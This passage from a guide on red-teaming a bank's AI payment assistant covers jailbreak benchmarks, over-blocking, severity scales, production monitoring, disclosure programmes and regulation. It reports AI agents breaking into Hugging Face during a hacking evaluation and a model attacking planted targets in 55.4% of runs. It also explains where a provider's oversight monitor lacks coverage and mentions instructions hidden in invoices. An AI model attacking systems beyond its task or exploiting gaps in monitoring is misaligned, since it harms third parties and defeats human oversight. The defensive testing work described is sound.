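The most prominent figure is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. However, the figure has several limits:

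- OpenAI attacked the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production. The result therefore doesn't show how often an attack would get through the whole safeguard stack.
- The prompts were fixed. OpenAI separately tested attackers that adapt over several turns, where the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. Astra improved on earlier models there too, but the 91.5% doesn't include those attacks.
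- Automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. A new model might do better simply because it has different weaknesses.
- The figure doesn't count refusals of legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 87.5% on the same test, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

OpenAI took one sensible precaution against tuning to the test. Half the prompts came from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

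The evidence on Astra's over-blocking is mixed. Across general safety topics, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but in biology the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on. That version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but the share of harmless requests it stopped rose from 1% to 4.7%. The bank should expect similar trade-offs after its own fixes and measure them by topic, because an average could hide a large increase in one area.

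### A shared severity scale

OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft of its own rating system after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic believes the incident showed the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks.

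Anthropic's draft, which covers hacking, scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding, but may not lower it.

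Ratings on this scale can change even if the model doesn't. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

The first question suits help with hacking better than payments, because a theft from a customer is a loss even if the thief could have stolen the money another way. The bank should therefore keep its own P0–P2 scale, but it could use the other three questions to decide which of two P1 findings to fix first.

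Anthropic also adjusts its classifiers to block some requests that it would rather allow, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is the threshold fix on a large scale, and as usual it leads to over-blocking. The classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no hacking, so a bank that builds on Fable 5 shouldn't count on them to stop a request for help with forging cheques.

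### Watching production

Even thorough retesting shows the bank how its assistant behaves only during the tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argued in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (February 2026) that companies should treat security failures as "expected operational conditions rather than exceptional events". They reason that all complex software has defects, and that language models are harder to verify than ordinary programs because their behaviour varies. Documents, tools and stored memory also give attackers many ways in. Some attacks will therefore get past any tests and guardrails, so companies need continuous monitoring and a response plan, as security teams already have for computers and servers.

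The paper lists 14 kinds of threat and what to log for each. For hidden instructions, the list includes the documents the system retrieved, their sources, and a hash of each passage (a short code that changes if the text changes). If passages in invoices from 30 unrelated customers had the same hash, the bank would have good reason to suspect an organised attack, even if each invoice looked harmless alone.

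The case for monitoring is strong, but reading requests at random may find few missed attacks. Suppose the assistant gets a million requests a day and the filter misses five attacks. If staff read a random 1,000 requests a day, they will find a missed attack about once every 200 days. Reading the messages that scored just below the threshold should work better, but it won't reveal attacks that the filter scored as harmless. The bank should therefore also trace attacks back from the damage they cause. When a customer disputes a payment, an investigator should be able to retrieve the conversation, the document, the filter scores, the tool calls and the versions in use.

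Logs like these are themselves a risk. In one of the paper's examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly, but its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. The bank should mask such details before saving anything and regularly check that the masking works.

Providers' monitoring can help, but its coverage varies. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that examines the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI doesn't apply it to an older programming interface, Chat Completions, and it can't automatically pause some requests on the newer one. A bank could therefore lose this protection through its choice of interface. Even with the monitor, a bank still needs a check before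 each transfer, because an alert may arrive after the money has moved.

An incident should also lead to new tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI took the hardest problems from that evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding test infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, which makes the result more informative. It also warns that Astra's zero rate on two planted targets is limited evidence about other situations.

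The bank can do the same on a smaller scale. After a fraud case, an investigator removes the customer's details, a tester confirms that the attack works on the version that was live at the time, and a colleague writes variants. Honest messages that the filter blocked should go through the same process, because they show the kinds of over-blocking customers experience.

### Reports from outsiders

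Customers and independent researchers will also find faults, and they need a way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies handle these reports badly. Many offer no official way to report a jailbreak, most programmes require broad nondisclosure agreements, and developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often using unpublished criteria. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

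Both authors have a stake in the question. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They accept that publishing a working jailbreak before the fix would help criminals, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix. They propose time-limited embargoes, public grading criteria, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would alert every affected company. CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988, already does this for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 meets some of these demands. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

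Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if a lasting fix does take long-term work, an early report lets a company add a temporary block or switch off a tool.

The bank should publish a contact address, acknowledge each report within a day or two, explain the severity rating it assigns, and agree on a date after which the researcher may publish. It should also promise in writing not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. If the fault is in a vendor's filter or model, the bank has to pass the report to the vendor, because the vendor's other customers may be exposed too. The bank's contracts with testers must therefore allow this.

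## Reporting the results and meeting outside requirements

Most people who rely on a red-team test didn't take part in it, so they can judge it only from the report. The head of payments has to decide whether to release the assistant, and an auditor or a regulator may ask for evidence a year later.

### What the report should contain

| Item | What to state | What a reader can't judge without it |
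|---|---|---|
| System under test | Versions, settings, thresholds, tools, and known differences from the live system | Whether the results apply to what customers use |
| Attacker access | What the testers could see and change, and which successes they repeated with a customer's view | Whether a real attacker could do the same |
| Attacks and budget | Sources and families of attack, tries per scenario, and total hours and queries | How hard anyone tried |
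| Scorer | Criterion, version, cutoff, measured error rates and number of ungraded replies | How many successes are false or missing |
| Successes | Counts, totals and uncertainty for each kind of harm, with a description of every severe case | Whether a good average hides a serious fault |
| Over-blocking | Honest requests tested and wrongly refused, by topic | Whether the filter recognises attacks or refuses nearly everything |
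| Untested areas | Languages, input types, tools and attackers left out | Where the results say nothing |
| Fixes and retests | Status of each finding, who retested it and on which version | Whether the fault is gone |
| Independence | Who tested, who paid, who set the scope and who could edit the report | How far to trust the rest |

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, recommends breaking the results down by type of harm and attack technique, then reading the failures. It allows teams to change a pass mark after seeing the results, but only with evidence and a written record. The bank's report should therefore give the original pass mark as well as the final one.

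The source of the attacks matters as well as their number, because a single total can hide differences in what each source reveals. In one of IMDA's case studies, the British testing firm Advai attacked CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai's material included 300 prompts from one public collection, 100 from another and 386 that people wrote for this test. The public prompts gave a quick first impression, but the testers needed the tailored ones to find weaknesses specific to the service.

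Readers should also see some of the test conversations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, has them give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the developer from showing only its best examples. The bank could attach every severe failure and five random conversations for each kind of harm to the restricted copy of its report.

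### A weak summary and a sound one

Many people will read only the summary. A weak one might be:

> Release 42 passed comprehensive red teaming and blocked 99.5% of attacks.

A sound summary of the same invented test takes a paragraph:

> From 2 to 13 November, four testers, three of them from an outside firm on a fixed fee, attacked a copy of release 42 with the live settings. An automated tool also made ten attempts at each of 2,000 scenarios. About 100 of its 20,000 attempts succeeded (95% interval 91 to 145). No attempt in the 600 payment scenarios moved money without approval, so at 95% confidence at most 0.5% of similar scenarios would allow this within ten attempts. The assistant wrongly refused 40 of 5,000 honest requests, including 31 of the 1,000 about fraud. The testers found one P1 fault, which we have fixed and retested. We did not test voice messages or attacks spread over several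 sessions.

The 99.5% in the weak version is correct, but a reader can't tell whether the other 0.5% were rude replies or stolen payments.

The estimate of 100 successes comes from checking the scorer by hand. People confirmed 90 of the 120 attempts it flagged, then found one more success in a random sample of 2,000 from the other 19,880. This suggests that the scorer missed about ten successes, and possibly as many as 55. The payment result needs no correction of this kind because the testers checked the dummy ledger, but the 0.5% limit assumes that the 600 scenarios were independent.

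The bank should next work on reducing the assistant's refusals of honest questions about fraud. The assistant refused 3.1% of these questions but only about 0.2% of other honest questions, so customers who had just lost money were among the most likely to get no help.

### EU duties on model makers

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to red team general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most powerful models and could do widespread harm to public health, safety or society. Developers must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed the duties would cover only about five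 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules only after one year for new models and two years for existing ones, which means August 2026 and August 2027.

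The safety chapter offers developers one way to comply. Those who sign it agree to make their safety measures, which may include input and output filters, robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and to test this in their evaluations. By the time they release a model, they must send the AI Office a report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The report also covers how they ran and scored the evaluations, what access the testers had, and the limits of the safety measures. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one first.

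The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. Developers have to consider how others are likely to use a model, but they can't test the bank's prompt, thresholds and payment tool.

### Duties on firms that build applications

Article 55 doesn't apply to the bank because it rents its model. The AI Act's duties on application builders depend mainly on what the application does. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Article 9 requires testing before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Neither article explicitly requires red teaming, but a company would probably struggle to show that its assistant resists malicious invoices without testing it on some.

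These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union postponed them through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

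An assistant that answers questions about accounts and makes payments probably isn't high-risk under the Act. A system that assesses whether someone should get credit is high-risk, though the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If the product team lets the assistant score loan applications, the bank would take on the high-risk duties. Most of these fall on the system's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it into service under its own name. If the bank bought a finished assistant, the vendor would have most of the testing duties, and the bank would have lighter ones, such as following the vendor's instructions and monitoring the assistant's use. The Act can apply to a British bank only if it offers the assistant in the EU or people there use the assistant's output.

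The postponement doesn't change the bank's duties under payment and data protection law. Financial regulators may also have expectations. IMDA's guide, for example, refers banks to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on managing AI risk.

### US rules

In the United States, the main rules affecting red teaming have concerned disclosure by model makers. An executive order of October 2023 told developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California passed a law, SB 53, in September 2025. As passed, it requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the results of those assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't prescribe a particular red-team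 test, and it doesn't cover a bank that rents a model from a developer.

### Voluntary guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, has issued several documents on AI testing in 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January. NIST followed it with AI 800-3, on statistics, and in August released a draft of AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026). ANSI (2026), which coordinates American standards, describes AI 200-2 as a method for organisations to build their own assessments. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluations.

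The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a series about testing AI. ISO (2025) lists the general overview as published, but the part on red teaming is unfinished. ISO registered that project in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN also lists it on its page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore announced a proposal for another part, on testing generative AI, in April 2026.

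| Guidance | Status | What it asks for or covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Define the objective, choose and run automated benchmarks, then analyse and report the results |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published, February 2026 | Statistical models that state the uncertainty in benchmark scores |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | A four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals |
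| IMDA Starter Kit | Version 1.0, January 2026 | Set thresholds, test the whole application and its parts for five risks, analyse failures and retest after changes |
| NAAIMES best practices | Published, July 2026 | Good practice in running evaluations; excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published, November 2025 | Apply existing software-testing standards to AI |
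| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | In development | Plan, carry out, document and report red teaming of any AI system |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In development | Assess systems that turn prompts into text, using methods that include red teaming |

Most of the finished guidance is about benchmarks, which are easier to standardise than creative attacks. This guidance will help the bank run its regression suite and report the results, but not find new attacks. A vendor that claims to follow "the ISO red teaming standard" should explain which document it means, since ISO hasn't published one. In the meantime, the OWASP manual gives more detail on attack methods.

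IMDA's guide is the closest match for the bank because it covers applications and gives practical advice on red teaming. It tells testers to measure how often the application refuses requests and how many messages an attacker needs to get an unsafe reply. It also recommends that people check a sample of the judgements made by language models. But it covers only applications that produce text and leaves agents to a later version, so it offers little help with testing for unauthorised payments. Each organisation also sets its own thresholds, because a medical assistant needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Two banks could therefore both report that they had met IMDA's baseline after passing very different tests.

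### Who should do the testing

Outside testers may notice what the designers missed, and their findings are more credible to customers. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* makes this case after testing an assistant for Singapore Airlines with IMDA. Resaro sells such tests, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because a product team that wants to launch soon has a reason to stop looking for problems.

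Applications need outside testing as much as models do. AI Verify Foundation (2025), which IMDA set up, paired 17 companies that had built AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. It argues that connecting a model to a company's data and systems creates more places for something to go wrong, while much AI testing work still focuses on models.

The EU's safety chapter defines independent external evaluators as people or firms that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free from its control when they reach their conclusions. Even an outside testing firm would struggle to meet that definition if it gets most of its income from one bank, as would a vendor that tests its own filter. The bank should pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result, let the testers add attacks to the scope, and attach their report unedited, with any reply in a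 separate document.

Independent testing is of little use if the testers lack time or access. The safety chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, including the time to design them and analyse the results. It also requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. A developer that can't find anyone qualified has to treat the lack of an outside test as a source of extra uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, includes outside testing before release in its comparison of eight AI companies, which gives those companies another reason to allow it.

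The bank can't hire outsiders for every change, so its own staff will do most of the testing. They should report to the head of risk, not the head of the product. The safety chapter has a similar rule for large developers: the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or products. For a major release, or a new tool that can move money, the bank should also pay for an outside test.

### Who should see the results

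Publishing the results lets outsiders check the bank's claims and helps other banks that use the same filter. Promising before the test to publish a summary also makes it harder for the bank to hide a bad result.

Keeping the report confidential protects customers until the faults are fixed, and test conversations may contain personal data. The list of untested areas is a particular problem because it is among the most useful parts of the report to both honest readers and attackers. Managers who expect every finding to become public may also order gentler tests.

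Most of this conflict disappears if different readers get different versions.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Engineers who fix a fault | Everything about that fault, including the attack |
| Those who approve releases, internal auditors and regulators | The full report, including untested areas, with the attacks available on request |
| Suppliers of the model and filters | Any finding that affects their product |
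| Customers and the public | Methods, totals, over-blocking and broad limits, once the severe faults are fixed |

The EU's safety chapter takes a similar approach. The AI Office receives the developer's report without redactions, except those national security law requires. Developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The safeguards exception is easy to defend, but the commercial one is easier to abuse because a developer could describe an embarrassing failure rate as commercially sensitive.

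The chapter also protects the outside evaluators that developers give access to after release. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data and following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk. This partly answers Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about secrecy that continues after a flaw is fixed, but it doesn't help researchers who find a jailbreak without being chosen as evaluators.

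The bank could put the same 30-day limit in its contracts with testers. If a severe fault takes longer to fix, the testers could disclose that it exists without revealing how to exploit it. The bank would then have a strong reason to switch off the affected tool until the fault is fixed.
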